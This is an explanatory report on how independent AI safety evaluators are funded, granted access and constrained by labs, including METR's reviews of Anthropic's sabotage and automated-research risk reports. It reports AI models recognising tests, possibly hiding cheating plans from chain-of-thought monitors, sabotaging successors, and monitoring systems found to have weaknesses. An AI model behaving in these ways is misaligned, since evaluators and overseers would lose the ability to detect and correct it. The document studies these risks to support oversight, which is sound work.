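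Tom Cunningham's case is a stronger example. He left OpenAI for METR in 2025 and contributed to a METR report the following May that covered OpenAI. According to Bak-Coleman, the report's checklist does not mention his old job. Cunningham had written publicly about the move on his own website. Wired reported that he left because he thought OpenAI's economic research was drifting into advocacy. A reader who knew this might suspect him of a grudge rather than loyalty, but either suspicion is a reason to disclose his old job in the report.

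Bak-Coleman also points to a researcher who consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the company's GPT-4o. Transluce's policy requires its people to report potential conflicts, but they must step aside automatically only if they work for the lab, or if they, their spouse or their dependants have a significant financial interest in it. Transluce decides case by case whether people who previously consulted for a lab must step aside.

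Goodfire builds tools for seeing what happens inside AI models. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, reportedly contributing about $1 million of a $50 million round. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations, including Goodfire, would become embedded assessors (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). So a company that OpenAI's main rival has invested in is now judging OpenAI's safety work. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still has it, but would not bar the arrangement. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing drug's maker can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

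Anthropic's small stake in Goodfire gives Anthropic little power, and Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements contain nothing about control. OpenAI also chose Goodfire, and presumably knew about the investment because Goodfire had advertised it.

Most of these loopholes are in the checklist, not in the standard's general duty to disclose any relevant conflict. An honest evaluator would disclose a recent job under that duty without being asked about it. But the duty leaves the evaluator to decide what is relevant, and people with a conflict are poor judges of that. Specific questions are easy to add, and Bak-Coleman's proposals on past work and job offers would improve AEF-1 even if every evaluator has so far behaved well.

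Other objections are harder to answer. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who gives his shares in a lab to his sister, founds an evaluator with their father's charitable money, and gets a job offer from the sister halfway through testing her model. The checklist could easily include questions about siblings and donors, but no question could stop evaluators who want to do the job again from hoping to be invited back.

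### Few funders and one movement

Bak-Coleman's larger complaint is that the evaluators resemble one another. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Page Hedley, who runs the forum member Guidelight, has been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and a programme director at an effective altruist charity.

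The field's biggest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, himself an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded it, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay that collects such ties, found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced any grant. (Its total for the funder's grants is inconsistent, but the personal ties are public.)

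The essay's best example is SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores AI companies on safety. Tallinn is its main funder, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first but has lowered its score three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. An outsider can't tell from the scores alone whether SaferAI is honest and Anthropic is the best of a poor group, or whether SaferAI is being slightly generous to its funder's investment.

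AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to judge what models can do. This is true and explains why the ties exist, but it doesn't make them harmless. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity built on oil money paid for the inspectors. He expects to hear that particular donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former lab employees have sold theirs. Those steps remove some real stakes, but he says his concern is the structure and whether the public will see it as legitimate.

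The oil comparison is imperfect because someone with an oil fortune would be expected to want lenient inspectors, whereas effective altruists began funding AI evaluation because they feared AI. Some White House officials distrust the evaluators for that reason too, and call the movement's warnings doom-mongering. Evaluators can hardly be biased both for and against the industry on every question, but they could be too ready to believe that AI is dangerous in general and too ready to trust the one lab that their friends founded to be careful.

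*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by someone who shares the evaluators' fear of extinction from superintelligent AI, argues that evaluations became the flagship project of the movement to prevent it and ended up serving the AI companies. A reply argues that a binding law is easier to pass when competent evaluators already exist, because the law then only has to make labs work with them. The two sides disagree about whether a voluntary system leads to a compulsory one or takes its place, but neither thinks the evaluators want the labs to win.

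### The sponsor of FrontierMath

An earlier dispute shows how a hidden stake can damage trust in work that was probably sound. In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, hundreds of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, and the best models solved under 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch did not publicly acknowledge until then that OpenAI had supported the project.

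In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known of OpenAI's involvement. Some might not have helped if they had. OpenAI also turned out to have access to most of the problems and their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would keep to itself.

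Nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated, but the score's reliability depended on a promise the public had not known about. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got about 10%. Epoch offered innocent explanations for the difference from OpenAI's result: OpenAI might have used more computing power, and the two had used different versions of the problem set.

Epoch published that lower score about its own sponsor, which is evidence that sponsors don't always get the result they want. Keeping the sponsorship secret did more harm than the money itself. AEF-1 now requires this kind of disclosure, and SecureBio guards against the other problem, developers' access to the test. It keeps some questions entirely private, withholds the answers to its other private questions from developers, and checks whether models do suspiciously worse on the questions nobody else has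 seen.

### Caring about AI and gaining from a verdict

Every outside critic has some stake, because evaluators, officials and bishops all live in the world that AI will change. A more useful test is whether a critic would gain from giving a different verdict on the same facts. Suppose Larkspur's model is safe, but a critic announces that it is dangerous. A critic who has bet on Larkspur's shares falling makes money from the mistake, while one who only wants hospitals to be safe gains nothing, and the false alarm may deprive the hospitals of a useful tool.

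Caring about the outcome still affects verdicts, and can do so without distorting anyone's view of the facts. Suppose two evaluators agree that there is a 30% chance that Larkspur's model is dangerous. The first thinks missing a real danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so they should recommend delay whenever the chance of danger is above 10%, the point where the two expected losses are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). The second thinks the mistakes are equally bad, so they should recommend delay only above 50%. At 30%, the first would honestly recommend delay and the second would honestly recommend going ahead.

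Readers can allow for this if the evaluators publish the 30% figure and the evidence behind it along with their recommendation, but not if a critic's hopes have altered the figure itself.

Commitment to a cause can also give critics a stake in the verdict, even if they own no shares in any company. A campaigner who has predicted disaster for ten years would find a clean result embarrassing, and donors may give less after good news.

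A person with no interest in the subject would avoid these biases but would also have little reason to spend three weeks looking for a fault. Many of the people who exposed corporate frauds had something to gain from doing so. Rules on conflicts of interest should therefore focus on critics who would gain from a particular verdict, for example through shares, fees that depend on the result or pending job offers. Critics who are committed to safety should only have to disclose it, unless they have become determined to find danger.

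### Several critics with opposed stakes

Courts hear a lawyer with a stake from each side and have a judge or jury decide. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, the buyers' and sellers' agents both gave valuations that were badly wrong, but the midpoint of the two groups' averages was $13.7 million, very close to the experts' estimate.

Suppose each evaluator on a panel scores a model's danger out of 100, leaning 6 points too high or too low, with a typical random error of 8 points. If the random errors are independent, the typical error of the panel's average is the square root of (remaining lean² + 8² ÷ number of evaluators), where the remaining lean is the average of the evaluators' individual leans.

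| Panel | Typical error in points |
|---|---|
| One evaluator who leans | 10 |
| One evaluator with no lean | 8 |
| Four who lean the same way | 7.2 |
| Sixteen who lean the same way | 6.3 |
| Four, two leaning each way | 4 |
| Four with no lean | 4 |

Adding evaluators who share a lean soon stops helping, because the error in their average can never fall below 6 points on this measure. This is the strongest reason to worry about shared funders and a shared movement, even if each evaluator is competent and honest. Two pairs with opposite leans do as well as four neutral people, who would be much harder to find. Real leans will not cancel so neatly, and nobody knows how large they are.

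Opposed critics may also search harder than neutral ones. *Advocates* (1999), by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, explains why. Suppose a regulator wants evidence both for and against launching Larkspur's model, cannot see how hard an investigator works, and can base rewards only on the decision that follows. Each search, done properly, succeeds half the time. A neutral investigator who does both has a one-in-four chance of finding evidence on both sides, which leaves the regulator as undecided as if no one had searched. Rewarding the investigator for that outcome would therefore also reward doing nothing. Two advocates, each rewarded only if the decision goes their way, both have a reason to search.

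Each advocate also has a reason to hide what hurts their side, so the arrangement depends on the opponent's ability to find it. Claims have to be checkable, and both sides need similar access and money. Someone competent also has to weigh the results, because opponents cannot be left to settle the matter themselves. Babcock's students had the same file and still disagreed about what a judge would award.

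Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. Rival labs have the skill and motive to find faults, but they would also learn each other's secrets and benefit from exaggerating what they found. For these reasons, some people told Curi that fierce competition made the idea unlikely. Goodfire's position at OpenAI involves a much milder version of this conflict. If Anthropic's small stake in Goodfire affects its work there, it gives Goodfire a reason to look hard, although readers should know about the stake when they read the findings.

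The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks labs to embed several organisations with differing viewpoints and to let them report where they disagree with one another and with the lab's staff. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which is less likely than most to share the usual evaluators' assumptions because its business is hosting models that anyone can download. But a frontier lab still chooses whom to invite, so it can assemble a varied panel that excludes everyone who would be pleased to find something wrong.

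## What are outsiders allowed to see and say?

A frontier lab that chooses its evaluators also decides what to show them, and it usually has some control over what they publish. These terms can matter as much as who pays for the evaluation.

### What each kind of access can establish

Anyone can test a model that is already on sale. METR assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 without the companies' involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Such a test shows what a model will do for a customer. If Larkspur's model helps someone attack a hospital in twenty small steps, a paying user can find that out, but not whether Larkspur already knew or whether its staff are using a more dangerous model that is not on sale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside assessments still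 rely on public products and information, which rarely show whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result.

Some evaluators get to test models before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, but testers' access varies. In June 2026 METR (2026) had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out an answer, which can help a tester distinguish a plan to cheat from a mistake. For an assessment dated 3 September, Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could see its chain of thought on two of them.

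Early testing can catch a fault before the public encounters it. But the results cover only the tests that evaluators had time to run, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Argon, another model Apollo assessed, misbehaved significantly less than its predecessors but remarked more often that it might be in a test. It once wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". These remarks made Apollo less confident in the improvement.

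Evaluators can learn more from a model's internals (the numbers that make it up and the activity inside it) and from its training records, which include copies saved at different stages of training (checkpoints) and transcripts of what the model did. An evaluator can use these records to look for the cause of a behaviour, for instance by checking whether training rewarded the model for deceiving its testers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do damage inside the lab long before its release, perhaps by tampering with its successor.

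Many risks depend on the lab's procedures as well as on the model, and evaluators need company documents to learn those procedures. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR could then assess each company as a whole, whether or not it had a release coming up. But companies write their own documents, so an evaluator who reads that Larkspur monitors all its AI agents still has to check whether it does.

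Employees help outsiders find their blind spots, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR. An engineer at Larkspur might mention to an evaluator that the monitor crashed one weekend and nobody checked what the agents had done. The engineer could be mistaken or hold a grudge, so the evaluator would need records to confirm the story. But without the conversation, the evaluator might never have asked for that weekend's records.

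### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how far readers must still trust the company. They call the grades AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditors do | Is it possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audit a particular system in a limited time, relying heavily on what the company tells them | Yes. This is the best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
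| AAL-2 | Look at risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Verify continuously, and thoroughly enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

A clean result at AAL-1 means roughly that Larkspur's model is acceptable if Larkspur told the auditors the truth. A clean result at AAL-4 would hold even if Larkspur had tried to fool them, for example by giving them a safer model than the one it uses.

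Brundage and colleagues think an auditor's access should be proportional to the audit's scope and to the level of assurance it aims for. They also want results to expire, because an update to a model or to the software around it can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. If Larkspur changes its model a month after a three-week audit, the auditors may have to repeat some of the work.

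### The September promises

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic, and Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. The term "employee-like" is vague because access varies among employees, for example between a new marketing recruit and the head of safety research.

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on what such access should involve. More than 100 people have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Other signatories work for METR, Transluce and AVERI, which would benefit from generous terms. They set five conditions:

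1. Evaluators must be meaningfully independent. A lab may not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings. They control what their reports say, and they disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest.
2. Labs should embed several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints, and let them report disagreements.
3. Evaluators must be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and able to speak to the lab's board without a filter. The lab may redact their reports only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, personal privacy, security or public safety.
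4. Labs must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and confidence that they will keep their funding.
5. Evaluators should get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, except where customers' or other outsiders' sensitive data is involved.

Altman's pledge concerned the fifth condition. OpenAI addressed some of the others on 22 September, when it published principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted them to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity such as training a model. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety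 case, and whether training rewards deception. OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before publication and the option to request redactions.

Apollo Research welcomed the promises, but its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators in labs could achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the labs' decisions.

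### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations, each with its own task: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for subversion, meaning a model working against the safety controls on itself or its successors. They will check four claims by OpenAI: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will see selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and records of suspicious behaviour, and will publish two reports.

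METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run, as far as the agreed access allows. This arrangement is fairly generous because METR can investigate something unexpected without waiting for OpenAI to define a new task.

Transluce's pilot is shorter, with staff working on site for six weeks from early December to check how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access. It can ask for more, and will report which requests OpenAI refused. The two organisations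 intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Turning down that much money is some evidence of independence, but OpenAI might still want to buy Goodfire, which gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with it.

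The published terms meet the forum's conditions only in part.

| Condition | Where OpenAI's programme meets it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control | OpenAI approves the staff whom Transluce sends |
| Different viewpoints | Four organisations take part | OpenAI chose all four, and they mostly study different questions |
| Openness | Assessors can publish, and Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affected their conclusions | OpenAI can seek redactions on broad grounds, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
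| No retaliation | Transluce can take disputes to the board's safety committee | Transluce's published terms contain no protection from lawsuits or loss of funding |
| Access | Assessors see some internal models and training records | OpenAI limits each assessor's scope, and nobody can read its internal messages |

The programme differs most from ordinary employment in how it limits contact with staff. An ordinary employee can ask a colleague why a test was cancelled. OpenAI gives Apollo a list of approved employees, and if anyone else contacts the assessors, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that person. Von Arx thought that only two of the four organisations could talk to employees at all, and noted that none had access to OpenAI's Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work.

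OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expected to deepen these relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Both replies have some merit. The forum's letter was only two months old and set conditions that no lab had agreed to, and a lab might sensibly begin with a small pilot. But the critics were judging OpenAI by a phrase Altman himself had used.

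Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for voluntarily choosing good assessors, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a later agreement with the White House and did not mention the pledge. The assessors have barely started, so for now only the programme's terms can be judged.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic moved faster than OpenAI. METR had published its November assessment of Anthropic 11 days before OpenAI announced its programme.

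Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also called for embedded evaluators in September, as did Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Google DeepMind does not seem to have named assessors or published terms since then, so outsiders cannot compare the access it gives evaluators with OpenAI's. OpenAI has in effect drawn more criticism because it published details of its arrangements.

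### What the assessors can publish

A redaction right is a lab's contractual power to remove information from an evaluator's report. OpenAI's agreements with its assessors are more permissive than some earlier arrangements, but METR said in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had required review and approval of the post. A communications team exists to protect a company's reputation, so it is a poor judge of what the public should read about a safety test.

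Under the November agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may say how the redactions affect its conclusions, a right it calls "meta-transparency".

An evaluator's right to disclose that findings were removed is useful even if the evaluator can't reveal what they were. Suppose an evaluator reaches ten findings about Larkspur's model, three of them bad, and Larkspur removes two of the bad ones. Readers who don't know about the redactions see one problem in eight findings and are reassured. If the evaluator discloses that two findings are missing, readers can work out that there may be as many as three problems in ten, and can ask Larkspur about the missing two. Larkspur also has less to gain from removing them. But readers still don't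 know how serious the missing findings are.

Apollo's rule about conversations with employees raises the same difficulty. Apollo may not publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and a careful evaluator would look for confirmation anyway. But if the engineer's story about the crashed monitor at Larkspur were true and the logs no longer existed, the evaluator could report only that Larkspur had refused to confirm something.

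OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property "and other non-public information", which describes nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Yet Apollo's main argument for embedding evaluators was that some of the worst risks arise during internal use. If Transluce discovered that an unreleased model was deceiving OpenAI's staff, it could be unable to tell the public.

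The full report does go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. If the committee uses its powers well, Transluce could have a large effect, but nobody outside OpenAI would see that effect. The public would be trusting one part of OpenAI to respond to a report about another.

### Three dismissals

Embedded evaluators depend on employees willing to talk to them. In the week before 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang was a programme manager who helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

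OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. On 9 October it called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were "about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI also described a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations. OpenAI did not disclose what the violations were or connect them to METR.

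The three researchers tell it differently. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT never finished doing so. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning readable, and the researchers' joint letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

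In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committee and two of its other oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking a story to The Information about the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They said they had followed the working norms of the time. They argued that if conduct that was normal in September was a reason for dismissal in October, nobody at OpenAI could know what was allowed.

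OpenAI has not publicly disputed that Korbak was METR's contact, so some communication with METR was part of his job. The dispute is over whether he told METR something he should not have. Both accounts could describe the same act. If he had sent METR a document that it needed but OpenAI had not cleared, he could honestly say he was doing his job, even though OpenAI could honestly call it a violation. There is no public evidence that this happened. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the rules that applied when he sent them to settle the question, and OpenAI has published neither. Employers often have good reasons to keep personnel files private, but outsiders cannot check OpenAI's account without them.

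The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI still works with METR, which is one of the four assessors, but Korbak thought the second fear had come true. After the November announcement, he wrote that Altman's promise had been "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, took the dismissals as evidence of the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and might be expected to sympathise with the researchers, but the likely effect on their colleagues is the same whoever was right. An employee who read that OpenAI had dismissed METR's contact over communication with METR would hesitate to volunteer anything to Apollo. A public, written rule about what staff may tell assessors would help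 honest employees and make a real breach easier for OpenAI to prove.

### Subpoenas to critics

Critics without access to a lab don't sign agreements with it, but the lab can still put pressure on them. In 2025, during its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits for documents or testimony.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. Encode had campaigned for California's law on frontier AI, and Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages about the law, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for his group's communications with journalists, congressional offices and others about OpenAI's restructuring.

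Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas were a normal part of a lawsuit. He pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding groups that had joined the dispute. This is a reasonable question, because a critic paid by Musk, who owns a rival lab, would have a large stake that the public would want to know about.

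The explanation fits a request for funding records much better than a request for messages about a state law. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great. A small nonprofit must find a lawyer to answer a demand that costs a large company very little to send, and its sources may worry that the lab they complained about will see their messages. Whatever OpenAI intended, other small groups could reasonably conclude that criticising it was expensive. The forum's letter would not have helped them, because its protection from retaliatory lawsuits covers only embedded evaluators.

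### Which secrets justify which limits

Labs have good reasons to keep some things secret. A detailed report could help a rival train a better model or help attackers get past a safeguard. Transcripts may contain customers' private conversations. Publishing the capabilities of an unreleased model might also encourage a race, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's game-theory model.

These are mostly reasons to limit what evaluators publish, and much weaker reasons to limit what they see. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies in other industries routinely show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and testing laboratories under strict terms. For the most sensitive material, a lab could let only part of the evaluator's team read it, on site and under a tighter confidentiality agreement. Each extra reader still adds some risk of a leak, so it is reasonable for the company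 to screen Transluce's staff for security and make them use OpenAI's devices. Screening becomes a problem only if OpenAI uses it to exclude people who are likely to be critical.

Security justifies withholding the instructions for breaking a safeguard and delaying a report while the lab makes repairs, but not delaying it indefinitely. If the evaluator can publish after, say, 60 days whether or not Larkspur has fixed the fault, Larkspur has a reason to hurry. Without a deadline, it could postpone the report by working slowly.

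The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is broader than any of these reasons justifies. OpenAI could fairly withhold a model's name, its scores and the method that produced it. But reporting that an internal model had deceived its supervisors, and that OpenAI's tests had missed the deception, would help a competitor very little.

It is harder to decide which internal messages outsiders should see. A company's Slack contains customers' problems, personal matters and business plans that have nothing to do with safety, and staff may write less frankly if outsiders can read everything. These are good reasons to keep outsiders out of most channels, but weaker reasons to keep METR out of the ones where engineers discuss the training run it is assessing.

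Limiting Apollo to approved contacts is the least justified restriction. Employees already know the company's secrets, and OpenAI could require Apollo to keep those secrets confidential no matter which employees it talks to. A list of forbidden topics would protect the same information. Requiring Apollo to report approaches from other employees mainly lets OpenAI learn who wanted to talk, which will discourage the people with the most awkward things to say.

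Someone also has to decide whether a redaction protects a trade secret. Under Transluce's terms, a disagreement goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI and then to executives and the safety committee, so everyone who judges it is part of OpenAI or its parent foundation. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to the board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator with the full text could check whether the redacted passages described a training method or a failed safeguard.

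## What did METR's reviews of Anthropic find and change?

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best-documented case of an outsider checking a lab's arguments about its own safety. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. It also tested Anthropic models before release and worked inside the company to study how fast those models were improving. METR usually agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but it often disputed the evidence.

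### The pilot report on sabotage

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a practice risk report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. It considered nine ways that sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Much of its case rested on three claims about Claude Opus 4, which was already on sale: the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

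METR received a draft on 20 August, including the passages that Anthropic planned to remove from the public version, and could question staff in a shared Slack channel. METR also tried to check whether the company's answers were true, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It listed the assumptions its conclusions would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm them. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, so that it could find any contradictions. Anthropic agreed and let METR contact volunteers privately. METR noticed no substantial inconsistency, but it had managed only one interview by the time it published, so this was a weak check on the company's answers.

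The checklist still led Anthropic to find a mistake. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought. If a developer penalises a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing the plan down, and its chain of thought will look clean whether or not the model is safe. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer was presumably an honest error, but Anthropic found it only because an outside reviewer asked again.

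An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published version listed 12, three of them significant, although a few of the 12 were new. METR still thought that Opus 4 could have learned to pursue bad aims almost by instinct, without writing out any reasoning that Anthropic could catch. It considered this unlikely and agreed that the risk was low. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into Opus 4 compared with earlier models.

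### Opus 4.6, reviewed after its launch

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. METR received the sabotage report on the model six days later and published its review on 12 March, five weeks after the release.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR had two main objections. First, Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in Anthropic's artificial test scenarios because it recognised them as tests. These tests had already missed some milder misbehaviour, so METR suspected they had missed more. Second, Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 lacked dangerous abilities was a small survey of its own employees.

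METR asked more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers reassured it. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training exercises rewarded models for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the exercises, and that people had done a basic check of those.

Anthropic had measured how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In another private answer, the company told METR that this experiment had flaws and that the published score probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about Anthropic's other experiments.

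METR also said it was confident partly because Opus 4.6 had already been on sale for weeks without a major incident. No one can have this evidence before a launch. If METR had reviewed the same report on 4 February, when its opinion could still have affected the release, it would have had less reason to agree.

Two weeks later, METR published the results of a different exercise. According to its list of updates, a METR staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses.

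### The survey with a missing answer

METR's harshest review, published on 8 May 2026, covered the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and development (R&D). The fear is that AI could speed up dangerous research, including research on AI itself, so much that people could not control it. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of the standard tests for this ability had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it, and Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

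METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists several faults in the survey, including that the lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1%. Anthropic would have got the same result if all 16 had put the chance at 40%, which is not very low.

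Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic messaged those five and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or had changed their minds on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, though it read only summaries of the conversations. But even without pressure, following up only the alarming answers biases a survey, because it corrects mistakes that overstate the model's abilities and not those that understate them. The survey's wording also favored lower answers. It told employees that the survey was a main input for ruling a danger level in or out, and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

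One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. It was only one answer of 16, but without it Anthropic could no longer say that none of its employees believed the model met the threshold.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. The company had argued only that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but progress could still speed up dramatically if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people just chose the direction.

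METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not support it, and said it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. METR agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a field of research during months of public use.

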